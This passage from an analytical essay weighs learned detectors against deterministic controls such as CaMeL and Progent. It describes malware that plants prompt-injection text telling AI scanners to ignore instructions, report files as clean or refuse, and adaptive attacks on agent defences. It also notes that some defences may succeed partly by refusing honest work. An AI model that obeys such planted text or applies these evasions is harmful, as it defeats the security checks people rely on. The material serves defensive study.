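The last assumption is the furthest from ordinary practice. Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but concede that the one they construct may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. The theorem seems most relevant to a company that uses a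 model from a supplier it doesn't trust, since the supplier could have trained the model to obey hidden requests. If the model and the attacker also share a secret key, Ball and colleagues show that even a much slower filter fails.

A second theorem shows that a model's harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to an output filter that runs for longer than the model. This requires a harm that the filter can't easily recognise, such as the long-term consequences of a complicated business plan. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filtering is easy if anyone can readily tell whether an answer is harmful. Instructions for making a weapon are probably closer to that easy case, because a novice has to be able to understand them. But they become harder to filter if an attacker gets the model to write them in code.

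Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorem only partly applies to Anthropic's latest classifiers, because the first stage of those classifiers reads the model's internal activations. This is a reason to prefer them to a small filter that sees only text, though it doesn't prove they are secure.

### A certificate that would settle the question

For malware, the most useful certificate would cover the changes attackers actually make. Researchers could collect disguised programs from past attacks, compare each with an earlier version of the same malware, and count how many of the changes fall within the certified set. They could also pay skilled testers to disguise harmless test programs, to see whether attackers would switch to changes outside the set. The detector would also have to catch most new malware and flag fewer than about one harmless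 file in a thousand. A certificate that met these conditions for even one common file type would be a strong argument against the view that a learned detector can't be a security boundary.

Even defining a certificate is harder for prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a classifier of the sentence's meaning gave the same answer after every one-word change, it would get at least one of these sentences wrong. An attacker can also change every word of a harmful request without changing what it asks for. A useful certificate would therefore have to cover every wording that gets the same harmful help from the model, and edit distance doesn't describe that set.

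## Whether real attackers adapt to detectors

A detector that guarantees detection under only some changes, or under none, can still be worth having if attackers rarely make the changes it doesn't cover. The people who want a detector for sorting alerts or making attackers work harder are mostly right if most attackers never think about it, but if many study it and respond, the sceptics' attack results better predict how it will perform.

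Available records suggest that attackers often do adapt, usually with low-effort tricks. The records are less useful for studying skilled adaptation, because the attackers who adapt best leave the least evidence.

### The easy path

A common scenario in early research on fooling image classifiers was an attacker adding computed marks to a stop sign so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to changes too small for a person to notice, as most research on defences assumed, and found no compelling example. For example, a spammer can write a message from scratch, and someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view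 boxing match can crop the picture heavily because viewers will tolerate it to see the fight.

Gilmer and colleagues thought malware authors had even more freedom, since they can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. Companies often deploy learned malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them, and in places where attackers have little incentive to try. For example, a detector might look for known malware that unskilled criminals use, or send files already known to be malicious to the right expert. The argument for using detectors for triage is similar. Gilmer and colleagues also thought a faulty classifier may be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change.

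The best-known evidence on what attackers do comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by academics and by engineers at companies including Meta and Norton. The paper examines a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a well-known company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs for the 40 most commonly imitated domains. It could not confidently classify 9,174 of them, and these were sent to human analysts. Two of the researchers searched these uncertain cases for signs of deliberate evasion and stopped once they had 100 examples, after looking at 4,600 screenshots.

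These are the tactics they found in the 100 pages, some of which used more than one:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

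These tactics require no mathematics. They partly worked, in that the detector could not classify the inputs with high confidence and a person had to review them.

The other 4,500 or so screenshots showed no sign of deliberate evasion. They confused the detector because they differed from its training data, for instance when a company had changed its logo. If the unreviewed half was similar, only about 200 of the 9,174 uncertain cases involved deliberate evasion. A later paper by several of the same researchers mentions more than 9,000 "evasions" in one month at a security company, which appears to be the same figure. Quoting it as a count of adaptive attacks probably overstates their number more than 40-fold.

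*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) also examined whether such pages fool people. A security company supplied screenshots of hundreds of phishing pages from late 2022 that its detector had not scored highly enough to block automatically. Most were so poorly made that the researchers expected people to become suspicious. They then showed a selection of good and bad ones to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised some of the pages as fake, but the best ones deceived most participants, including IT experts. Some phishers therefore evidently fool both the detector and people, but one who removes a logo to evade detection may lose victims, which is the kind of loss that Lowd and Meek's cost measure counts.

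### Adapting without gradients

Attackers can adapt to detectors without computing gradients, for example by blurring a logo because logo detectors exist. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that phishers do try to evade image classifiers and sometimes succeed. Despite the paper's title, they can't rule out that some of the 100 pages came from a gradient-based attack, because a finished page rarely reveals how someone made it. On a poster about the work, they say that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can yet prove it.

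The distinction also matters less than it seems. In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker could follow much the same strategy as their own attack without computing gradients, by making random changes, keeping whichever helped and repeating.

Researchers who work on network intrusion detection make a stronger claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical there, because outsiders can't see a deployed model's parameters and have no convenient way to query it. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them independently. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view, particularly of detectors that keep changing. But both papers rely on work by Apruzzese and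 his collaborators for the claim that real attackers don't use gradients, so neither adds independent evidence for it. The 2026 paper also says that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowing the model or querying it. If those attacks work, the impracticality of more sophisticated ones gives an operator little reason to feel safe.

Practitioners have another reason not to worry about gradient-based attacks. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that a criminal's main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious features in common, not optimising an evasion. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many more common attacks already get past its detectors. That is a sensible way to allocate a budget, but the failures he describes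 are a reason to doubt the detectors.

A 2021 competition gives some idea of how hard it is to evade learned detectors. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to alter the code, without changing how the pages looked, to get them past seven learned detectors. The detectors returned a score for every query. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two researchers at Kaspersky, used only 320 queries, but made their last submission on the final day of the 42-day contest because they had waited to see how their rivals did. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably with a program that required little human effort.

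Apruzzese and colleagues use these figures to argue that query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort. They also suggest that real attackers use crude methods probably because those are good enough, not because better ones are out of reach. If defenders fixed the blurred-logo problem, some phishers would presumably put in the extra days, and a detector's record against today's phishers would then be a poor guide to its performance.

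A live service can be harder to probe than the competition's detectors were. Facebook's spam defences, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, examine the account before a classifier judges the content of a post. They check whether a program is operating the account, whether it is fake or stolen, and whether its activity looks like a spammer's. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which check caused this, and the same post may get a different response next time. The first check alone stops most programs that send test posts in quick succession.

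### Spam, phishing kits and polymorphic malware

Facebook needs layered defences because some spammers are professionals. *Facebook Immune System*, an older paper by the company's engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers who were well funded, employed skilled people full time and controlled networks of infected computers around the world. This account is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers mostly ignore defences, though it may apply mainly to very large and profitable targets.

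Email spammers have adapted to filters for at least two decades. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example of image spam that a spammer drew from scratch to defeat statistical detection. Filters can read text in images with character-recognition software, so attackers distort the letters. The image shows what the spammer was trying to do, but not how many copies reached an inbox.

Apruzzese and colleagues point out that phishers have used these distortions for decades, and that several of the tactics in the table above are versions of them. Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker's knowledge lasts. For these tricks it seems to, since the distortions still confused a commercial deep-learning detector in 2022.

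Criminals who sell phishing kits, ready-made sets of pages and scripts, have automated some of this work. Akamai's *Catch Me If You Can* describes kits that fill each page's code with random values, so that a signature taken from one copy doesn't match the next. The page looks the same to the victim. Akamai, which sells security services, thinks such pages are more likely than average to succeed when the web address has no bad reputation, but this is its judgement, not a measured rate.

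Polymorphic malware encrypts its main code and gives each copy a different decryption routine, so two copies may have few bytes in common. This is weak evidence of adaptation to learned detectors, because malware authors were already doing it to defeat signatures. A learned detector can treat the encryption as suspicious, but it may then flag legitimate programs, because some software companies also pack or encrypt theirs.

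Video pirates also adapt. Gilmer and colleagues mention people who get copyrighted material past automatic checks by cropping it or by filming a television screen. They also cite a report of pirates who got at least some films past YouTube's copyright software by hiding them inside 360-degree videos. These attackers had clearly studied what the detector checked for.

### Malware with text for AI analysis tools

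Since 2025, malware authors have begun to adapt to a newer kind of detector, a language model that reads a suspicious file and reports on it. This adaptation is a useful test case because researchers could observe it almost from the start.

In early June 2025, somebody anonymously uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal from the Netherlands. It contained text instructing any AI model that processed the file to ignore its earlier instructions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) shows that the attempt failed against some language models, but its researchers could only speculate about the author's motives. The sample looked unfinished, according to Check Point's *AI Evasion*. Some of its code didn't fully work, and it displayed information about the computer that real malware would normally send to its operator. Eli Smadja, a research manager at the company, called the malware "naive"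 in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, but expected attackers' methods to improve.

A year later, similar text was appearing in malware meant for real victims. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and passages about nuclear and biological weapons. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but an AI scanner reading the file from the top would process this one first, and the attacker presumably hoped it would make the model refuse to continue. In packages from what appears to be the same campaign, another security company found text telling the model to report the package as clean. A third approach repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious code.

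In August 2026, the security company ESET reported the technique in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 had put a short request for help building a nuclear weapon into a script comment. The script was designed to install another program, which the group uses to deliver further malware. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that UAC-0099 usually targets the transport and energy sectors and has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

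These cases show that attackers now expect language models among a target's defences, but nobody has reported that the comment stopped any scanner from reading UAC-0099's script, or that the earlier spyware escaped detection this way. ESET also notes that in other recent attacks UAC-0099's malware checked for common malware analysis tools, so the group seems to respond to whatever tools it expects its targets to have.

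Even a group with such connections used a simple one-line comment. The comment takes almost no effort to add and doesn't affect the rest of the attack, so it is worth including even if it works once in a thousand times. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers prefer low-effort methods. But it also suggests that attackers will quickly make low-effort adaptations whenever defenders adopt a new kind of detector.

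The harm the comment can do depends on how the triage tool handles a refusal. If the tool treats a missing answer as a clean result, anyone who can provoke a refusal can get a file through. ESET advises companies to run further checks when an answer is missing, and never to let one language model decide alone that code is safe. With those checks in place, the comment would probably draw attention to the malware.

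### How AI changes the cost of adapting

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. A criminal had to choose between working hard on a few valuable targets and using the same automated attack on thousands of people. They think AI agents remove the need to choose, because an agent can tailor an attack to each of thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, and the attacks can be profitable even if most of them fail. If they are right, many of the attacks that Herley called non-scalable will become scalable.

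Their argument is mainly about finding and exploiting software flaws, but it can be extended to detectors. In the earlier break-even example, if AI cut the cost of developing an evasion from $10,000 to $100, the attacker would break even after 112 targets instead of about 11,100. A defender who retrained after 10,000 targets would then be far too late to keep the attacker from making a profit.

Whether AI can cut the cost that much depends on which part of the attack is costly. Evasion took little computing even before language models. Evans (2016), in *Classifiers Under Attack*, reported that his team's program for altering malicious PDFs needed about 46 hours on an ordinary desktop computer to evade one version of Hidost with all 500 starting files, or about five and a half minutes per file. The hard part was designing the program, especially a reliable way to check that each altered file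 still did its harm. This fits Berlin's remark about the cost of engineering. Language models are good at writing software, so they may reduce the cost that has kept ordinary criminals from doing what Evans's team did.

The claim that language models make it easier for real attackers to evade detectors remains an inference. The strongest laboratory results on automating evasion with language models are for prompt injection and jailbreaks, such as the searches by Nasr and colleagues and by Kurakin and colleagues. Researchers still seem to lack good measurements of how many hours or dollars a language model saves an attacker against malware, phishing and intrusion detectors. The results from prompts may not carry over, since an attacker can reword a request more freely than they can change a working program.

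*From ML to LLM* (2024), a laboratory study, suggests that newer models can also help the defence. It describes a tool that adds phishing features to copies of legitimate pages. Three specialised phishing detectors caught far fewer of these pages than usual. A detector based on a language model that can also interpret images held up better, though some pages still got past it. The tool didn't search for each detector's weaknesses, so this was a milder test than an adaptive attack.

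Criminals and spies have started to use language models inside malware. ESET discovered PromptLock, a program that has a language model write the scripts it uses to search, copy and encrypt a victim's files. ESET considers PromptLock a proof of concept, and its destructive function was inactive. LAMEHUG was part of a real attack. Splunk, a company that sells security software, reports that Ukraine's computer emergency response team found it in phishing emails, disguised as an AI image generator. Code that a model writes anew on each computer should be harder to match with a signature, but neither discovery shows how often such malware evades detectors that catch other malware.

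There is even less evidence on whether AI speeds up the defenders' response. Cylance sent out its patch within three days in 2019, and Anthropic had a new classifier for the Amazon technique in under three weeks in 2026. But these were different problems, and both companies had received a detailed report of the weakness. Defenders usually have to discover an evasion themselves first, which may take longer than retraining.

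Faster retraining is also of limited use if the retrained detector is no better. In his 2016 talk, Evans gave early results from retraining Hidost on files that had evaded it:

| Version of Hidost | Harmless files flagged | Success rate of a new evasion search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 100% |
| Retrained on evasive files | 77% | 49% |
| Retrained on evasive files and more harmless ones | 0% | 100% |

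Adding more harmless files to the training data fixed the false alarms that the first retraining had caused, but erased all the gain in robustness. Evans described these experiments as unfinished, and they concern one detector with a particular set of features. But they suggest that a company could retrain its detector daily with AI's help and still lose to an attacker who reruns a search after each update. Retraining works better against an attacker who keeps using an old tool. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker's method doesn't depend on the current detector, the defender can collect the method's output and train on it.

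### Evasions that nobody records

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it contained more than 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that attacks on learned detectors are rare, because victims can report an evasion only if they notice it and know that a learned detector was involved. Even then, a company has little reason to disclose how someone got past its defences.

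The phishing study has a related problem. The researchers looked only at pages that the detector was uncertain about. If an attacker had used a gradient-based method that worked very well, the detector would have confidently classified the page as harmless, and the researchers would never have seen it. Their selection method was suited to finding partly successful evasions, so it is not surprising that the ones they found were crude.

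In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing emails that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. The emails came from recipients' reports, so the sample probably excludes any that also fooled the recipient.

Employee reports can greatly understate how many phishing emails are adapted to evade detection. Suppose 1,000 phishing emails get past a company's filters, 900 of them crude and 100 carefully adapted. If employees report 30% of the crude emails and 2% of the adapted ones, the company receives 270 reports of crude emails and two of adapted ones. Adapted emails make up 10% of those that get through but only 0.7% of the reports. The reporting rates are invented, but Draganovic and colleagues found differences of this kind in how easily people recognise fake pages.

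Malware records have the same gap. EMBER2024 includes initially missed files only because antivirus products flagged them later. A file that no product ever flagged would be indistinguishable from a harmless one.

Published reports can also make some kinds of adaptation look more common than they are. Text about nuclear weapons planted at the top of a script is easy to spot and makes a good headline, so most examples researchers find will probably be published. A file that someone has altered until a classifier passes it may look ordinary. The growing number of reports about planted text therefore doesn't show that planting text is attackers' main response to AI tools.

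None of this proves that there are many undiscovered skilled evasions. Anyone who thinks there are has to explain why investigators, who sometimes obtain criminals' tools, prices and private messages, haven't found more signs of them. Still, the scarcity of recorded cases is only weak evidence that skilled evasions are rare, because there would be few records even if they were common.

### Data that would settle the matter

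Incident reports would be much more useful if they listed each detector the attack passed, with its version and score. They should also include whether the attacker had tested earlier versions of the attack, over what period, and how much the successful version differed from the failed ones. With a few hundred such reports, researchers could estimate how many attackers adapt and how much effort it takes them. Companies might share these details confidentially with a body that publishes only totals, since a public list of successful evasions would help other attackers.

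Investigators who seize an attacker's computers could look for copies of commercial detectors, substitute models and scripts that test one variant after another. They would then not have to infer the attacker's method from a finished file. Apruzzese and colleagues also call for forensic methods that could determine from an altered input how someone produced it.

A company could measure adaptation directly by running two detectors of similar quality on the same traffic. One would block what it flags, and the other would only log it, giving attackers no feedback and no reason to adapt. Both will get worse as ordinary traffic changes. Suppose both start with a detection rate of 95%, and after six months the blocking detector is at 70% and the silent one at 90%. The difference of 20 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of adaptation, though probably too low, because some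 evasions that attackers develop against the first detector will also fool the second.

The company would still need a way to find attacks that both detectors missed. It could send a random sample of traffic for thorough analysis, but attacks are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. For phishing pages, it could check old records against blocklists from several months later, after victims and other companies have identified many more of the pages. This would still miss attacks that nobody noticed.

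## Whether other controls can take the detector's place

Advice not to rely on a detector as a security boundary is useful only if another control can serve as that boundary. That depends largely on whether anyone can state the harm as a rule about actions. "Never send customer records to an address outside the company" is such a rule, and ordinary code can enforce it without understanding the records or guessing why someone wants to send them. Enforcing "Never run a malicious program" requires judging what a program is for, and the same remote-control software can serve support staff or an intruder. Cohen also proved that no algorithm can recognise every virus without error.

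### A plan that the attacker can't rewrite

CaMeL, a design for language-model assistants, enforces rules about which actions the assistant can take. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the assistant's work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never receives emails, web pages or other untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools.

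This division alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes may get it to return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

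CaMeL closes the gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model reads only the request. It writes a short program that gets the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
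2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The address inherits the email's tag, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. If the address belongs to a trusted contact, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

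If the email also contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the privileged model never reads it, so the program has no forwarding step. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return a false address, but the reminder goes there only if the user approves. The tags, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data, so a policy can stop the assistant from sending a salary list to anyone outside the payroll team.

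### How much useful work is left

The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that the system completed 67% of tasks with provable security in AgentDojo, the simulated office described earlier. A later version of the paper reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later figures to tests with OpenAI's o3 model.

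Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured a larger loss in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the policy checks off, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it succeeded in 18 runs with each model. Sixteen tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the researchers have built a rival system, but losing nearly half the successful runs would put off most users.

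The plan itself provided most of the protection in these tests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the user's task gave the agent no reason to call, such as a payment tool when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. With the policy checks off, one attack succeeded with GPT-5.2 and four with MiMo-v2.5, out of several hundred completed runs. The checks blocked these as well. The tests used AgentDojo's stock attacks, so they may understate the benefit of the checks, which looks small here beside their large drawbacks. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the other 47 combinations.

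A fixed plan works badly when the agent has to find out what to do as it goes along. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. It introduces 60 tasks that all do, and includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model tested, perhaps partly because CaMeL needs policies written for each new set of tools. Filters also did badly. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Protect AI's detector reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 1.7%, probably because it removed the helpful instructions too.

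CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of CaMeL without policy checks on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance and similar professional tasks. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL requires a model to write a complete program before seeing any data, which is hard, and models that program better presumably manage it more often.

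Some designers accept permanent limits on what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". These designs suit an assistant that only books meeting rooms better than one expected to handle any task.

### Where the guarantee stops

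CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when several protected agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents each ran CaMeL separately. A coordinator had to get a list of job applicants from a database agent and have a third agent send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator copied it into its message to the third agent along with the summary. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

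The researchers, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0% with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks than the benchmark's might succeed against the unprotected model.

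Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's tracking itself. For example, a program might mark every customer as rich and then remove the mark from those with a low balance. For a customer with a high balance, the program skips the second step, so CaMeL never tags the mark as secret, and a later step can reveal it in an email. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that rules out this whole class of leaks, so engineers don't have to repair them one by one.

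A proof of this kind does not help when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. In 1,296 attacked runs of the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the only two successful attacks came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. A rule about where data came from can only allow or block all payments based on that file. Distinguishing a genuine request from a false one requires judging the content, which detectors try to do.

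A system can pass such decisions to the user, but people tire of approving things. If an assistant sends ten messages a day to unfamiliar addresses, its user would see 2,500 approval requests over 250 working days. Nearly all would be harmless, and the user would probably stop reading them for the same reason that analysts stop trusting alarms. Willison also worries about asking ordinary people to write security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades in application security.

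### Tests with attackers who adapt

Most of the published evidence for CaMeL and similar defences comes from fixed sets of attacks. The detectors broken in 2025 had looked strong on tests of this kind, so Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tried an adaptive attack on Progent, another defence that sits outside the model. Progent's rules limit which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and may relax them during the task. The attack tried to persuade that language model that a harmful action was a routine, authorised step.

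| | No defence | Progent, stock attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, email, calendar and files | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, which succeeded less often overall than the stock one. In banking, the adaptive attack did slightly better, with about one extra success in 72 attempts. But the agent completed two fifths fewer tasks with Progent than it did undefended, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Progent also let through one in ten of the stock attacks on the chat tasks.

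This is thin evidence for such an important question. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that ignored every attack in the third row on its own. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack template and acknowledge that it may have been weak. Their company also builds this type of security tool.

Ma and colleagues ran a much broader test with AutoDojo, an automated attacker. A language model proposes an injection, learns only how many times it worked, and revises it over six rounds. They used it against ten defences and five models on 57 AgentDojo tasks, with 389 combinations of task and attack. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that follows injections readily:

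| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Stock attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls, with a model as judge | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
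| ROPE | Traces the source of sensitive values | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan and traced data | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

Adapting the attack helped much more against the filters than against the defences that limit what the agent can do. The filters didn't reliably disrupt less ordinary work either. PIGuard and Protect AI prevented more of it than Progent or ROPE and still let more adaptive attacks through. CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed only 15 of the 57 tasks, compared with 38 for the undefended agent.

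The choice looks different on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with no defence, 1.5% with Progent and 1.8% with CaMeL. The agent completed 73.7% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 52.6% with CaMeL. All seven attacks counted as successful against CaMeL were in the travel tasks. At least some of them may have been miscounted, since Garby and colleagues note that AgentDojo can count a word-for-word quotation of a hotel review as a successful attack.

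These figures warrant caution. The attacker had six rounds and little feedback, far less than the attacker Nasr and colleagues used. Some of the researchers helped create ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard. Progent and DRIFT may also have succeeded partly by refusing work. When a user left the choice of action to an outside document, both often limited the agent to reading, which would block an honest instruction to act as well as a planted one.

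### Harms that depend on meaning

Checking an agent's actions doesn't help if the harm is in what the model writes. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. Instructions for making a weapon are also harmful as text, since the model only has to give them to the person who asked. Malware is similarly hard to check because its harm depends on what its author and user intend. Defenders can sometimes replace that judgement with a check that code can perform.

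Application allow-listing checks whether a program is on an approved list instead of whether it is malicious, so a new piece of malware fails to run even if it is unlike anything in any detector's training data. This works well for cash machines and factory controllers, which run the same few programs for years, but poorly for software developers, who create new programs many times a day. In an office of 1,000 people who each need one new program a month, a 20-minute review of each program would take 333 hours a month, or the full-time work of about two people. Those reviewers still have to judge whether each program is safe, and may use a detector to help them. The advantage is that they judge each program once, before it runs, and anything they haven't considered stays blocked.

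Attackers often get around allow-lists by using legitimate programs that are on them. Windows includes tools that run scripts, and an office suite may run small programs embedded in documents. If the list allows a tool but doesn't restrict what the tool runs, an attacker only needs to supply a script. Blocking the tools can break scripts that administrators rely on.

Requiring a digital signature is easier to manage, because one decision to trust a company covers all of its products. A signature proves who signed a program and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the program is harmless. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, included components signed with keys that its makers had apparently stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had added malicious code to SolarWinds' network-management software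 before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the compromised version. Strict signing rules also burden hobbyists and small developers, who may have to pay for a certificate before others can easily run their programs.

Sandboxing lets an unknown program run but limits what it can reach. Web browsers do this with the code on each page, so people can visit strangers' websites without anyone first deciding whether the code is malicious. This is probably the most successful case of replacing a judgement about meaning with rules about actions. Attackers do find flaws that let code escape, but browser makers can trace and fix them. Harm done within the rules is harder to prevent. A photo editor needs permission to change photos, and a malicious one can use that permission to encrypt them all. A backup program has to read every file on the computer, so it can't do its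 job in a sandbox strict enough to make it safe.

For dangerous answers from a language model, the main alternative to a classifier is to check who is asking, as OpenAI does for its strongest cyber abilities. Identity checks shut out some honest users, make approved accounts worth stealing, and fail when an approved person is the attacker. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory who had authorised access to the bacteria. Vetting can still reduce the number of people who might misuse a model from millions to thousands. But a service open to the public has to decide which questions require vetting, which again requires judging what the questions mean. The case for a classifier is therefore stronger here than for an office assistant, because no rule about actions can replace it.

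### When both layers miss the same attack

Many systems can use a detector and a deterministic control together, but people easily overestimate how much protection the pair gives. If a permission check misses 2% of attacks and a filter misses 5%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 0.1% get past both. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(check misses) × P(filter misses, given that the check misses).

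The second factor equals the filter's overall miss rate only if the two failures are independent.

Suppose an assistant pays bills, and its permission check allows payments only to accounts named in a bill that the user has asked it to pay. The attacks that get past the check are mostly forged bills. A forged bill also looks like an ordinary bill, so the filter misses 60% of them, although it misses only 5% of attacks overall. Out of 10,000 attacks, the counts would be:

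| | Filter flags | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check blocks | 9,420 | 380 | 9,800 |
| Permission check allows | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Both layers miss the same 120 attacks, 12 times the 10 predicted by multiplying the layers' miss rates. An adaptive attacker who knows or discovers that forged bills get past the check will send nothing else and will succeed 60% of the time, compared with 2% for the mixture of attacks. If the attempts are independent, three forged bills give a 94% chance of at least one payment.

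The percentages are invented, but the weakness is realistic. In one AutoDojo test, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker's text was written as part of that bill. PIGuard did not flag it, and the agent paid the attacker. CaMeL's policies stopped the banking attacks in these tests, but a check that let the agent pay new suppliers without asking anyone would probably have allowed this one.

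It is fair to assume that the two layers fail independently when their failures have unrelated causes and nobody has chosen the attack to get past both. For example, a software update might accidentally disable a permission rule, which has nothing to do with how suspicious a message looks. If the attackers are careless and copy old injections, multiplying the layers' miss rates may then give a reasonable estimate of how often an attack gets past both. Layers also fail together when they depend on the same component. If one program labels incoming text as trusted or untrusted for both the filter and the permission check, a wrong label can defeat both. An intruder with an administrator's password can switch both off.

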